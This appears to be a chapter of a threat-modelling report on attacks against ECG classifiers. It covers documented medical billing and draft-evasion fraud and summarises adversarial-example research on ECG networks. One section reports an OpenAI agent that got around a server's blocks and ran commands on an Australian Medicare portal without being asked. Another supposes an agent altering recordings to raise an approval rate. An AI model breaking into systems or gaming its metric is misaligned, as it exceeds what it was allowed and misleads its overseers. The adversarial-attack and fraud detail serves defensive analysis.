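The fraud case closest to an ECG classifier involved HealthFair, whose nurse practitioners and technicians examined members of Medicare Advantage plans on buses. According to the Department of Justice's *Matrix, HealthFair, and HealthFair Founder Agree to Pay $56.5M*, between 2015 and 2017 the company's staff diagnosed heart failure and arrhythmia even though the patients' ECGs and heart ultrasounds contradicted the diagnoses. HealthFair agreed in 2026 to pay $5 million and its founder $15 million. HealthFair's chief medical officer had brought the claims, which the settlement left as allegations.

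If the allegations are right, HealthFair ignored a test result that would have cost its customers money. It had no need to fool the test because payment depended on the diagnosis code, and the trace stayed in the file. A payer that compared the code with the trace would have caught the company, but that check would also have given later companies a reason to tamper with the trace.

Matrix, which bought HealthFair in 2018, paid the remaining $36.5 million over its home visits. It admitted that in numerous instances its forms did not contain enough clinical information to support diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and six other conditions. It had also calculated insurers' return on their investment in the visits, based partly on how much the new diagnoses raised their Medicare income. The government also alleged that Matrix staff reviewed the forms after each visit, urged nurses to add diagnoses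 they had "missed", and sometimes added diagnoses without the nurse's approval.

A much larger settlement in 2026 involved editing old records. *DOJ Continues Medicare Advantage Enforcement Focus with $541.5 Million Settlement* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a medical group in a Florida retirement community that received a percentage of what Medicare paid the insurers. Employees allegedly added diagnosis codes months or even more than a year after a visit, sometimes with clinical notes that looked invented. They also held "sprints" to add particular diagnoses across many records. The doctors and nurses who had seen the patients had not asked for any of the changes. The group reported itself to the government in late 2024, and the three insurers agreed to return the overpayments.

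In another case, people who read scans were among the accused. WilmerHale's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Suit Against Medicare Advantage Provider* (2025) reports that a California healthcare provider and a separate radiology group settled claims that they had submitted false diagnosis codes and conspired to do so. A team that relies on an outside reader to catch a clinic's false findings should check whether the reader also profits from them.

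Not every accusation against Medicare Advantage insurers has succeeded. KFF Health News' *UnitedHealth Wins Ruling Over $2B in Alleged Medicare Advantage Overpayments* describes a case that a former employee filed in 2011 and the Justice Department took over in 2017. A special master appointed by the court to examine the evidence recommended that the judge grant UnitedHealth's motion to dismiss the case.

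### Testing more people for artery disease

QuantaFlo is a device for detecting peripheral artery disease, a narrowing or blockage of the vessels that carry blood between the heart and the legs. It shines light into the skin and measures changes in blood volume, as a smartwatch's pulse sensor does. The usual test, the ankle brachial index, compares blood pressure at the ankle with blood pressure in the arm.

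The device is the subject of two disputes, and the settled one is about payment for the test itself. According to the Department of Justice's *Semler Scientific Inc. and Bard Peripheral Vascular Inc. to Pay Nearly $37M*, Medicare's billing codes require an ankle brachial index, and the FDA had told the manufacturer, Semler, that its devices did not perform one. Semler allegedly told doctors to bill under those codes anyway. In September 2025, Semler agreed to pay $29.75 million, and its former distributor Bard, which admitted some of the allegations, agreed to pay $7.2 million.

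The other dispute is about what insurers earn from a positive result. Lawrence (2025) reported in STAT that a law firm representing whistleblowers was suing UnitedHealth for using QuantaFlo to increase its Medicare payments, after the Justice Department declined to pursue the case. The suit was still pending on 1 October 2025, according to Orr (2025), *Whistleblower Suit Against UnitedHealth Continues After Semler, Bard Settle Related Cases*. UnitedHealth Group describes QuantaFlo as an FDA-approved device that helps clinicians diagnose and monitor the disease.

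The Lown Institute counted more than 1.3 million artery disease diagnoses at UnitedHealth between 2018 and 2021, and estimated that the government paid the company about $4 billion for them. Some of these diagnoses may not have come from QuantaFlo. Over the same period, screening with QuantaFlo and similar devices rose sharply among Medicare Advantage patients, while the rate of diagnoses fell among patients in traditional Medicare. The official US advisory panel on screening does not recommend testing people without symptoms.

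Neither dispute includes a claim that anyone altered the device's signal. In the settled case, Semler allegedly misdescribed the test to get it paid for, and in the pending one, an insurer allegedly tested as many members as it could. The same could happen with heart rhythms if an insurer mailed a patch to every member and recorded each case of atrial fibrillation. Many of those diagnoses would be correct, so the practice would be hard to classify as fraud. A threat model limited to false results would not cover it, though it moves money in much the same way as false results do.

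### Heart-monitoring companies

American payers distinguish three main kinds of heart monitoring at home. A Holter monitor records continuously, usually for a day or two. An event monitor saves the parts of the recording around symptoms or suspicious rhythms. Telemetry sends data to a monitoring centre as they are recorded. Payers generally pay the most for telemetry, and one device can sometimes do all three.

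In 2017 Spectocor and its owner agreed to pay $10.56 million over how the company enrolled patients. The Department of Justice's *Cardiac Monitoring Companies and Executive Agree to Pay $13.45 Million* describes the allegation that Spectocor advertised its Pocket ECG as offering all three services, but let doctors enrol patients only in the one for which their insurance paid most. A related company, Medi-Lynx, allegedly copied the process. It settled for $2.89 million together with Medicalgorithmics, which had taken control of it in September 2016, near the end of the period in question. Medicalgorithmics also makes the DeepRhythmAI model that Johnson and colleagues compared with human technicians.

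LifeWatch, a subsidiary of the monitoring company BioTelemetry, allegedly did something similar between 2014 and 2020. The Department of Justice alleged in *BioTelemetry and LifeWatch to Pay More than $14.7 Million* that the company knew the design of its online portal led clinic staff to choose telemetry by mistake, and that it ignored written notes from clinics saying the doctor wanted a cheaper service. In both cases the companies allegedly manipulated the order, which did not require misreading any heartbeats.

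BioTelemetry's largest settlement was about ECG analysis that its subsidiary CardioNet had contracted out to a company in India. US law bars federal health programmes from paying for services performed abroad. The Department of Justice's *Cardiac Monitoring Companies to Pay More than $44.8 Million* alleges that in 2015 technicians in India reviewed over 47% of the ECG data from Medicare patients' telemetry tests and over 88% of the data from event monitoring. It also alleges that, of more than 450 technicians there who reviewed telemetry data, fewer than 3% held the recognised American certificate.

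The CardioNet case matters for the map, which places technicians between the classifier and the report. A company saves money by giving the technicians' work to cheaper or less qualified people, and the clinic that receives the report may never know. A threat model that relies on technicians to notice a forged trace should record who employs them and what training they have.

Monitoring companies can also profit from making their monitors look more accurate than they are. Bloomberg Law's *iRhythm Reaches $45 Million Investor Deal in Heart Monitor Suit* (2026) reports a settlement with shareholders who alleged that iRhythm had exaggerated the accuracy and speed of Zio AT, another of its monitors. The company and its chief executive denied wrongdoing, and the court had not yet approved the deal. A firm with this motive would want good results in its validation studies, but would have no reason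 to falsify any one patient's result.

### A drug company that paid to shape an alert

Practice Fusion sold software for keeping patients' records. The software could show doctors alerts during an appointment, such as a suggested test or treatment. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion admitted in 2020 that it had solicited nearly $1 million from a major opioid company to create an alert about pain. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it, and both companies expected it to make doctors prescribe more extended-release opioids.

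Practice Fusion paid over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture. It also paid to settle civil allegations, including some about thirteen similar arrangements with drug companies. The drug companies allegedly chose the guidelines behind the alerts and the criteria that triggered them, and sometimes drafted the wording.

This is the documented case closest to an attack on clinical software. The opioid company could not change the software itself, so it paid the supplier, which could change anything. Section 2 warns of the same arrangement, with insurers and pharmacies working through a partner. The supplier had sold the medical judgement behind the alert, but a test with altered patient data would have found no fault, because the alert appeared exactly when its designers intended.

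An ECG classifier's alarm threshold is a similar weak point. A company that sells anticoagulants would gain if the supplier lowered the threshold for reporting atrial fibrillation, and doctors might see only a somewhat more sensitive product. To defend against this, a hospital would need to know who sets the threshold, who pays them, and whether anyone independent reviews changes. Under its agreement with prosecutors, Practice Fusion must get an independent body's approval before it uses any sponsored alert.

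### Enforcement totals, and the missing adversarial examples

In its annual national round of healthcare fraud charges, the Justice Department charged 455 people in June 2026, including 90 doctors and other licensed professionals, over more than $6.5 billion in allegedly false claims. The 2025 round, according to the Department of Justice's *Four Individuals Charged in Northern District of Texas* (2025), involved 324 people and over $14.6 billion in intended losses. One criminal organisation accounted for over $10 billion of the 2025 figure and about $3.7 billion of the 2026 figure, so the fall in the total doesn't show that fraud halved. The $3.7 billion was allegedly claimed for urinary catheters and other equipment that nobody received, a kind of fraud that doesn't need a false scan or ECG.

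Civil cases under the False Claims Act, the law behind most of the settlements above, are counted separately. Steptoe's *False Claims Act Year in Review* reports a record $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments for the year to September 2025, but that total includes every industry that deals with the federal government.

In these documented cases, people changed codes, ignored test results, edited old records, steered orders and sold influence over an alert. None of the cases involved an adversarial example against a diagnostic classifier.

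One criminal case from 2026 does involve an attempt to mislead an algorithm. A California hospice owner had allegedly enrolled patients who were not dying. He knew that Medicare and law enforcement watched the percentage of patients who leave a hospice alive, because a high percentage suggests fraud. Prosecutors say he paid a funeral home employee $1,000 to $3,000 a time for the details of people who had just died, billed Medicare for a few days of care for each, and created backdated records. If 40 of a hospice's 100 patients leave alive, adding 60 people who have already died lowers the rate to 25%.

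This would be an adversarial attack by Finlayson's broad definition, because the owner supplied data to change a monitoring system's output. It also fits Finlayson's expectation that people will game whatever measure the payer uses. But the owner allegedly invented patients' care, and the system he wanted to manipulate was a statistic for detecting fraud, not a diagnostic tool.

The enforcement record contains only the fraud that someone noticed. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate of up to $272 billion in medical fraud for 2011, many times what the government charges or recovers in a year. A well-made adversarial example would also be harder to spot than a billing code with no evidence to support it. But most of the settlements began with an insider: a Matrix employee, HealthFair's chief medical officer, two former CardioNet employees, a sales manager at Spectocor. Staff at a clinic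 that routinely altered ECG signals would have a similar chance to notice, and under the False Claims Act a whistleblower can receive a share of the money recovered.

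## Listing who would gain in other ways: concealment, feigned illness, blame and sabotage

Payment fraud leaves a claim that someone can audit. People who want a false result to get a licence, avoid army service, escape blame or cause disruption may leave no claim. For each of these attackers, the team records the same details as for a fraudster, plus what the attacker could lose by trying.

| Person | The result they want | What they gain | What it could cost them |
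|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot or life insurance applicant with a heart condition | A missed illness | A licence, or cheaper cover | An untreated illness; the licence or the cover |
| Conscript or disability claimant | A false alarm, or an illness that looks worse than it is | An exemption or a pension | A broker's fee; a criminal conviction |
| Patient waiting for surgery, or their doctor | An illness that looks more urgent than it is | An earlier operation | The doctor's career; another patient's place on the list |
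| Clinician or company after a missed diagnosis | A changed record of what the software or the staff reported | Escape from blame | Prosecution; a lawsuit that is harder to defend |
| Extortionist or hostile state | Often no particular result, only readings that stop | A ransom, or disruption | Prosecution, if the police can reach them |
| Investor betting against a device maker | Public proof that the device can fail | Profit when the share price falls | The money staked; a lawsuit |

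### People who need to look healthy

An airline captain in the United States must have a resting ECG at the first medical examination after turning 35, and every year from 40. An abnormal trace can lead to more tests and ground the captain. Someone whose atrial fibrillation comes and goes may pass honestly, because the rhythm may be normal during the ten-second recording. A two-week patch monitor would be much harder to pass honestly, so the motive to cheat grows with the length of the test.

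The pilot also fills in a form about past illnesses, and leaving something off it takes no skill. In 2023 the US aviation regulator was investigating nearly 5,000 pilots, all military veterans, who were suspected of hiding conditions for which they received disability benefits. Investigators found them by comparing their benefits records with the forms they had given the regulator. The same comparison would work just as well against a pilot who had tampered with an ECG.

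Truck and bus drivers in the United States also need a medical certificate, but the standard examination doesn't include an ECG, so most drivers have no ECG to forge. Life insurers may ask for an ECG from older applicants or for large policies. An applicant who hides an arrhythmia could pay lower premiums, but in most US states the insurer can cancel a policy over a false statement during its first two years. Applicants who expect to die soon have the most to hide, but this rule makes them the least likely to get a payout.

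Some patients would hide an illness from their own doctors to save money on treatment or, as Chang and colleagues suggest, to avoid the stigma attached to some conditions. Either way, the patient suffers most of the harm, such as a stroke that an anticoagulant might have prevented.

Hiding an arrhythmia is probably harder than faking one. A patient with hours of atrial fibrillation would need to disguise nearly every beat, and the signal Ono and colleagues used changed the label of only about one beat in ten. They tested only false alarms, on a volunteer with a healthy heart, but expected that an attacker could hide an arrhythmia by choosing a different target label.

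### The Taiwanese blood-pressure cases

Taiwan requires men to do military service and exempts those with severe high blood pressure. Because blood pressure changes through the day, hospitals send the patient home with a monitor that takes readings for 24 hours. The patient wears it unsupervised, like an ECG patch.

Focus Taiwan's *Actor Darren Wang among 28 indicted in military service evasion case* (2025) reports how, according to prosecutors, a ring led by Chen Chih-ming got around the test. Prosecutors say Chen and three accomplices taught conscripts to raise their blood pressure by holding their breath during the first measurements, and that an impostor then wore the 24-hour monitor the hospital issued. Taipei Times (2026) adds that Chen had bought several monitors, and that he or an accomplice would switch devices once the client was at home.

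The hospital then certified severe hypertension, and the conscript took the certificate to a local government office. The office changed his status to "under re-evaluation" or "undetermined" and arranged another hospital assessment, but an impostor wore the monitor for that one too. A committee at the interior ministry then exempted him from service. The second assessment used the same kind of unsupervised test as the first, so it added very little protection against fraud.

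Substitution means sending in a genuine recording or image from another person or another time. For an ECG, someone could stick the patch on a relative with atrial fibrillation. The classifier would read the relative's heartbeat correctly, but the result would be attributed to the wrong person.

Chen charged most clients between NT$50,000 and NT$500,000 (about US$1,700 to US$17,000). One actor, who lived abroad and couldn't attend appointments, allegedly paid NT$3.6 million and handed over his identity and health insurance cards so that someone else could go in his place. Chen went to prison in another case before they could finish, and the actor had to do his military service.

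The scheme seems to have lasted for more than a decade. Prosecutors allege in Focus Taiwan's *Actor Hsueh Shih-ling indicted for draft evasion* that Chen himself wore a client's monitor in September 2011, which led to a diagnosis of moderate hypertension. In May 2024, police investigating an unrelated fraud discovered the ring through messages about draft evasion on seized phones, not through the monitor readings. Chen's own phone records then led them to his clients.

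Courts have usually been lenient with evaders. A 2025 editorial in Taipei Times complains that judges typically give three to four months, close to the two-month minimum, and often let offenders pay a fine instead. The first verdicts on Chen's clients, in October 2026, carried longer prison terms. *台灣藝人逃兵役案｜唐禹哲廖人帥等9人全獲緩刑 須罰錢兼做義工*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports terms of six to 22 months for 14 men, 13 of them suspended. Nine of the men were entertainers, who must each pay the state between NT$300,000 and NT$1.3 million and do 60 to 150 hours of unpaid work. All 14 had confessed before the police came for them, so men who waited may receive harsher sentences. Chen received between 16 months and two years on each of 14 counts, and the court had not yet set his combined sentence.

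A man who weighed up the scheme in advance would have expected to pay a fee, face a small chance of discovery and probably avoid prison, in return for a lifelong exemption. A threat model that counted the scheme's illegality as a strong deterrent would have been wrong.

### Other ways of feigning illness

In a 2009 South Korean case, a broker had real heart patients present his clients' health insurance cards at hospital, so that the illness went into the clients' records. The Korea Times (2009) reported that his price was 20 to 30 million won for a client who wanted lighter alternative service instead of regular military service, and around 100 million won (US$83,000) for a full exemption. He said that emergency staff generally took the card from a patient with heart failure without checking who the patient was. Staff had good reason not to delay treatment, which made the fraud easier.

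*Three Espressos and No Sleep* (2026), a post on the legal blog Korean Law Demystified!, describes another scheme, in which an insurance agent recruited more than thirty policyholders between 2022 and 2025 to fake arrhythmia. He wrote a manual on how to fake the symptoms and produce abnormal test results, and took a cut of the payouts, which came to about a billion won. A court sentenced him to three years. If the clients used caffeine and sleep deprivation, as the title suggests, some of their abnormal readings may have been accurate, because both can speed up the heart and may cause extra beats in some people.

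Ten conscripts each paid a broker up to 2 million won to learn how to raise their blood pressure. Park reports in *10 Caught Dodging Draft by Faking Blood pressure* that they went without sleep for several days, drank coffee and smoked heavily before the examination. Their blood pressure was actually high when the doctors measured it. All ten received suspended sentences.

Some people change their bodies more slowly. Jung (2026), in *Man handed suspended sentence for intentionally losing weight to dodge conscription*, describes a man who learned that a body mass index below 16 would spare him active duty. He jumped rope 1,000 times a day, ate very little before the examination and got his index down to 15.3. Ten weeks later it was 15.5, so repeating the test did not expose him. A urine test suggested starvation or long fasting, but the court relied on messages in which he discussed the plan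 with friends.

Epilepsy gives doctors even less to measure, because they may diagnose it largely from descriptions of seizures, and the usual brain-wave test is often normal between them. *137 indicted in probe of military evasion, including musicians and athletes* (Park, 2023) reports that South Korean prosecutors indicted 137 people in March 2023 in an investigation into brokers who taught conscripts to feign epilepsy. One broker received five years in prison, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Broker who faked epilepsy to help celebrities and athletes evade military service*.

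These cases show that "false output" is too narrow a description of what an attacker wants. The weight was measured correctly, and the blood pressure probably was too, but the person had brought on the condition being measured. An ECG classifier tested only on altered signals could pass every test and still give the broker's clients the result they paid for. It helps for a threat model to record separately whether the signal is genuine, whether it came from the right person and whether that person was in a normal state.

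Disability claims can require stronger evidence. The US Social Security Administration's listing for recurrent arrhythmia requires an ECG, or a similar test, showing the abnormal rhythm at the same moment as the patient faints or nearly faints. A forged episode on a patch would not be enough, since the claimant would also need a faint at the right time. In a well-known US disability fraud, the Kentucky lawyer Eric Conn did not need to fool any test, because he paid doctors to sign medical forms that his office had already filled in and bribed a judge who decided the claims.

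Chang and colleagues suggest that patients might also fake results to move up a surgery waiting list. In a similar case in Germany, a liver transplant scandal that became public in 2012, doctors changed the data. They falsely reported that patients were on dialysis, which raised the score that decides who gets the next liver. The doctors had more access than the patients and may have believed they were helping them. A court acquitted one of the surgeons in 2015, partly because breaking the allocation rules had not been a crime when the data were changed, although Germany had made it one by the time of the verdict.

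Ranking patients for heart surgery by a classifier's output would create the same temptation. The patient most likely to benefit wouldn't need to know that anyone had tampered with the data, and the patients who lost their places would have no way to find out.

### Changing the record after a missed diagnosis

Unlike everyone discussed so far, someone who wants to avoid blame is concerned with a diagnosis that has already happened. This person wants to change the trace, the alert log or the notes so that a past mistake disappears or seems to be someone else's.

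The most extreme court case is that of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients. Shipman added false entries to his patients' computer records to make their deaths look natural. In one case, within hours of the patient's death, he entered a backdated history of angina (chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart). He didn't realise that the software also stored the real time of each entry, and police recovered those times from the surgery's computer.

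More ordinary cases involve records of checks that nobody made. In 2018, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged a nurse over the death of an 84-year-old man who had fallen in a care home. Relying on surveillance video, they alleged that she had recorded neurological checks she never carried out. As in Shipman's case, the allegedly false entries could be compared with a record that she could not change.

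After a patient has a stroke, several parties involved in an ECG service might try to alter the records to avoid blame. A technician may have dismissed a real episode of atrial fibrillation as noise, the company may have set its alarm threshold too high, or a doctor may have left the report unopened for a week. Each would want to change something different, and the company could change the most, since it usually controls even the log of who opened each report.

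A "normal" output can also protect someone who hasn't tampered with anything. In the service that Johnson and colleagues propose, a physician could say that the software had flagged nothing to review, and the company may answer that the physician remained responsible for the diagnosis. Neither has to lie, but each has a reason to prefer an arrangement that makes a missed illness the other's fault. If the service keeps the original recording, the software version, the threshold and the time of every alert, a court has evidence to use in its decision. Without those records, even an honest technician would struggle to prove that the software showed nothing.

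Patients can have the opposite motive. Someone suing over a missed arrhythmia would benefit from evidence that the clinic ignored an early warning. The patient can't access the company's log, but may control a symptom diary or data from a personal watch, and could add a complaint of palpitations after the event. A diary entry is weak evidence unless it has a time stamp that the patient couldn't set.

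### Finlayson's doubt about deliberate harm

In the 2019 *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson wrote that people could in theory use adversarial attacks on diagnostics to hurt others, but he thought this not particularly likely. He compared them to pacemaker hacks, which had been around for more than a decade, and said he didn't see many people motivated to carry those out.

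Researchers showed in 2008 that they could use radio equipment at close range to change the settings of an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. They could also make it deliver a shock. Doctors turned off the wireless function on Dick Cheney's defibrillator while he was US vice president, for fear that someone might use it to kill him.

A false ECG is a much less reliable way to harm someone than a hacked defibrillator. It works only if the victim is already ill, the false result delays treatment, and no other doctor notices the error in the meantime. Anyone able to get that close to the victim would have easier ways to do harm. The lack of known cases is only modest evidence that this hasn't happened, since a death from an arrhythmia looks natural and a doctor may have no reason to examine the device.

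Finlayson's argument is convincing when the attacker wants to hurt a particular patient, but most attackers who endanger patients through computers don't particularly want to hurt anyone. Criminals who use ransomware, for example, scramble an organisation's files and demand payment to restore them. Chang and colleagues list image storage systems and old versions of Windows among the weak points that let ransomware into hospitals.

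The evidence of deaths has become stronger. In 2020, an attack on the university hospital in Düsseldorf forced an ambulance carrying a seriously ill woman to another city, and she died. Prosecutors investigated the attackers for negligent homicide but concluded that the delay had probably not caused her death. In Alabama, a mother sued Springhill Medical Center over the death of her daughter, who was born with severe brain damage in 2019 while the hospital's systems were down. She alleged that staff had missed warnings on the baby's heart tracing because the display at the nurses' station wasn't working. The hospital denied wrongdoing.

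Economists at the University of Minnesota compared Medicare patients in American hospitals under ransomware attack with patients at other times and in other hospitals. About 3 in 100 would normally have died in hospital, and during an attack about 4 in 100 did. The economists estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The estimate can't identify those patients, and it leaves out people with other insurance. In 2025, a London hospital trust confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result during a 2024 attack on its laboratory supplier had contributed to a patient's death.

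These attackers stopped staff from getting any result at all, so none of them needed a false diagnosis. Security researchers call this an attack on availability. Chang and colleagues found that only 8.2% of the studies they surveyed dealt with the availability of healthcare AI, so a team that relies on that research may overlook the kind of attack with the best evidence of harm. An ECG machine with built-in interpretation can keep working while the network is down, but a central monitoring station or a service that reads every trace on a distant server can't.

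An extortionist could claim to have altered a hospital's results. Changing a few and proving it might be enough to make the hospital recheck thousands. This would be much more practical than trying to harm a chosen patient with false readings, because the attacker wouldn't care whose results changed or what the new labels were.

### States and insiders

The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, a ransomware attack that spread around the world in May 2017. It disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, and the health service cancelled thousands of appointments. The software spread by itself to any vulnerable computer, so England's hospitals were probably not its intended target. A hospital's threat model shouldn't rule out harm from a state's attack just because no state has a reason to target that hospital.

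An insider can tamper with computers through ordinary access. In 2009 Jesse McGraw, a night security guard at a medical building in Dallas, installed malicious software on computers there, including one that controlled the heating and air conditioning. He was preparing an attack on a rival group of hackers, and a US court sentenced him to more than nine years in prison. A list of people with a motive to falsify patients' results would have left him out, although he could reach the machines every night.

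### Investors who profit from a disclosed flaw

In August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report claiming that attackers could disable pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical, or drain their batteries, through a transmitter that patients kept at home. Muddy Waters had sold St. Jude's shares short, so it would profit if the price fell. The security company MedSec had found the flaws and taken them to Muddy Waters instead of St. Jude, in return for a share of the profits. St. Jude's shares fell by about 5% on the day the report was published.

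St. Jude sued both firms for defamation, and researchers at the University of Michigan questioned some of the evidence. But in January 2017, the FDA confirmed that the home transmitter had vulnerabilities that could let an intruder send commands to a patient's implant. St. Jude, by then part of Abbott, issued a fix. The FDA knew of no patients harmed by an attack.

The investor in this case made money from a medical device's weakness without attacking a patient or falsifying a result. Adversarial examples suit this motive unusually well, because a short seller only has to show an attack working once, on video if possible, and wants wide attention. A dishonest clinic would need the attack to work repeatedly without being noticed. For a short seller, even an attack that fails nine times in ten might be enough. The company's best protection is to find and publish the weakness first, since the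 short seller profits only from news that investors haven't heard.

Publicity about a security flaw can harm patients. Someone who reads that an implant or a heart monitor can be hacked may stop using it, which could be more dangerous than the flaw.

### An intruder with nothing to gain

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running commands or using websites, to complete a task. OpenAI was running this one internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had assigned it to research medical spending.

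Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government later released. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health body. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, deleted anything or kept its access.

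Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the server had been refusing the agent's requests and the agent found a way around the blocks. Officials rated the impact as low. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the breach happened while the model was searching for answers during an OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI had no use for the server's program files, and nobody had asked the agent to break in.

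A list based on motives would have missed this intruder, because the "gain" entry would be empty and a team might reasonably have crossed the intruder off. The "cost" entry fails too, because fines and prison can deter a conscript or a clinic but cannot directly deter software. They can influence only the company that runs it, which may not know what its agent has done. OpenAI noted the breach internally in August, nearly two months after it happened, and told the Australian agency in September by emailing an address meant for tips from the public.

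The list is still useful, because people decide which frauds are worth attempting, and the documented ones closely follow money and exemptions. But the team needs to go through the map a second time and ask what an intruder with no interest in the result could read, change or break at each point reachable from the internet. The test file means that the agent could write to the server as well as read from it. On a server full of ECG recordings, an agent with the same access might overwrite one by accident.

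The person who sets an agent's task may also unintentionally give it a motive to cheat. Suppose a clinic tells an agent to get more of its insurance claims approved and judges it only by the approval rate. The agent might find that some recordings are approved more often and start choosing those, or altering them. No one at the clinic would have to be dishonest, and its managers would see only a better approval rate. At a parliamentary inquiry in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, raised the more familiar danger that other people might use agents to do such things intentionally.

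In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon describes the breach as "not super-sophisticated" and agrees that it might never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Australian agency confirmed the weakness five days after OpenAI's email and took the portal offline the same evening. It then checked its own logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI described. A clinic could do the same only if its ECG server keeps such logs.

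## Checking whether an attack on an ECG classifier would work

The team now has to find out whether any of the people in the last two sections, who have reasons to want a false reading, could get one by fooling the classifier. Researchers have published attacks on ECG classifiers with success rates close to 100%, but in most of these attacks they altered a stored file on their own computer. Success rates can fall steeply when the target is a live recording, and a high rate may not apply to the specific false result an attacker needs.

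### What a live attack has to get past

In a typical experiment, researchers take a recording from a public database and a classifier whose internals they know. They calculate a change specific to that recording, add it to the file and run the classifier again. If the label changes, the classifier has a weakness. An intruder who can edit recordings on a service's server could exploit it in much the same way if they knew enough about the classifier.

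An attacker who can reach only the patient and the sensor has a harder task. They have to add an artificial electrical signal to what the sensor records (signal injection), which can fail in several ways.

The software's filters may remove part of the signal. Ono and colleagues used a filter that kept only 0.5 to 50 Hz. ECG sensors also typically take 300 to 360 samples a second, so they lose any finer detail.

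The signal may also arrive at the wrong moment, because the attacker doesn't know exactly when the device starts recording and their equipment can't place a signal at a precise point in the heartbeat. A change that fools the classifier when it falls on the P wave may have no effect a tenth of a second later.

The attacker also has to prepare the signal before the heartbeat it will alter occurs. Heart rate and movement can change within seconds, so a long signal may stop matching the trace. Ono and colleagues therefore made theirs shorter than a single heartbeat, and designed it to work on any beat.

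A faint change made for one recording tends to fail on another, so an attacker has reason to use a stronger, rougher signal. Ono and colleagues saw this effect in their own signals and note that it also occurs in physical attacks on image and speech software. But a stronger signal is more likely to register as an extra heartbeat, and someone reading the trace is more likely to notice it.

### Altered recordings that specialists still read correctly

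Han, Hu and colleagues ran one of the best-known experiments on stored files, described in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) and published in *Nature Medicine* as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020). They used 8,528 single-lead recordings from a public 2017 competition, each between 9 seconds and about a minute long and labelled as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another abnormal rhythm, or noise. They used 90% of the recordings to train a network that had won the competition, then attacked it on the rest. Before the attack, its average accuracy on the three rhythm labels was 88%.

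The standard attack methods, which come from research on photographs, can shift each sampled value separately. In a photograph the shifts add only a faint grain, but on an ECG they put small square steps into the line, which a heart can't produce. Han and colleagues solved this by spreading each change over neighbouring samples, so the altered line stayed smooth.

The smoothed changes altered the network's label for 74% of the test recordings it had read correctly. Two specialists, one of them an electrophysiologist (a cardiologist who specialises in heart rhythm), then compared original recordings with their altered versions. On average, they judged that 246.5 of 250 pairs belonged to the same class. In a separate test of 100 pairs, they tried to pick out the altered tracing. They were right 95% of the time with the standard method and 62% with the smoothed one, compared with 50% for guessing.

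The specialists often failed to spot the tampering but almost never got the diagnosis wrong. Han and colleagues explain that people rely on coarse features, such as the spacing of the spikes and the shape of the P wave, which small changes hardly affect. A physician who read the altered trace would probably report the right rhythm without suspecting anything, and the attack would fail. Smoothing helps an attacker when the software's label decides the outcome and a person only glances at the trace.

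The 74% success rate also combines easy and difficult targets. Han and colleagues tried to make the network classify atrial fibrillation as normal, but for all other recordings they accepted any wrong label. A normal trace classified as noise therefore counted as a success, although a clinic would probably repeat a noisy recording. Fewer than one in ten recordings in the set showed atrial fibrillation, so the overall rate is weak evidence of how easily someone could hide it.

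Han and colleagues also checked whether the attack depended on one exact waveform. They made 1,000 variants of one altered recording by adding a little random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified every one. The method also worked on 87.6% of the test recordings that they had successfully altered. An attacker therefore has some room for error in reproducing a signal, but the researchers added the noise to a file and used no sensor or moving patient.

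The researchers had full knowledge of the network and could edit the recordings directly. *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (Medical Xpress, 2020) reports that they acknowledged a hacker would find this difficult with data from a real device such as a smartphone, because the attack needs direct access to the data.

### ECGadv and its two kinds of attacker

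*ECGadv* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes two attackers. The first can edit the recording. This could be a cardiologist who wants to get a claim past an insurer's checking software, or a hacker who intercepts recordings sent from a patch to a cloud service. The second can't reach the file, or doesn't want to leave signs of tampering in it, and so disturbs the signal during recording.

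For the first attacker, Chen and colleagues used the same 2017 recordings and a different network. Their test was stricter than Han and colleagues' because the network had to give the specific wrong label they chose. They tried all 12 combinations of true and wrong labels and succeeded 99.9% of the time.

They also showed three cardiologists 48 traces in random order, made up of 12 originals and three altered versions of each. The cardiologists gave every altered trace the same label as its original and thought the small irregularities might be instrument noise. Han and colleagues' specialists also failed to notice the tampering, and it did not change their diagnoses.

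Earlier research had shown that electromagnetic waves could corrupt the measurements of cardiac devices, so Chen and colleagues thought the second attack was feasible. They lacked the equipment to try it, so they simulated it. They filtered the added signal, shifted it to 200 random positions and tested it on recordings they had not used to calculate the signal. The attack succeeded more than 97% of the time for every combination of labels, and 99.64% overall.

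That simulated rate depends on a signal that lasts for the whole recording, about 30 seconds. When Chen and colleagues shortened the signal, to as little as 5 seconds, the success rate dropped a lot in most cases. It held up best when the false label was "other rhythm", which covers so many patterns that a trace can easily fall into it. It also fell more slowly when the false label was atrial fibrillation. The researchers suggest that the network labels a whole recording as atrial fibrillation if any part of it looks that way. This would help someone fake atrial fibrillation, but not hide it.

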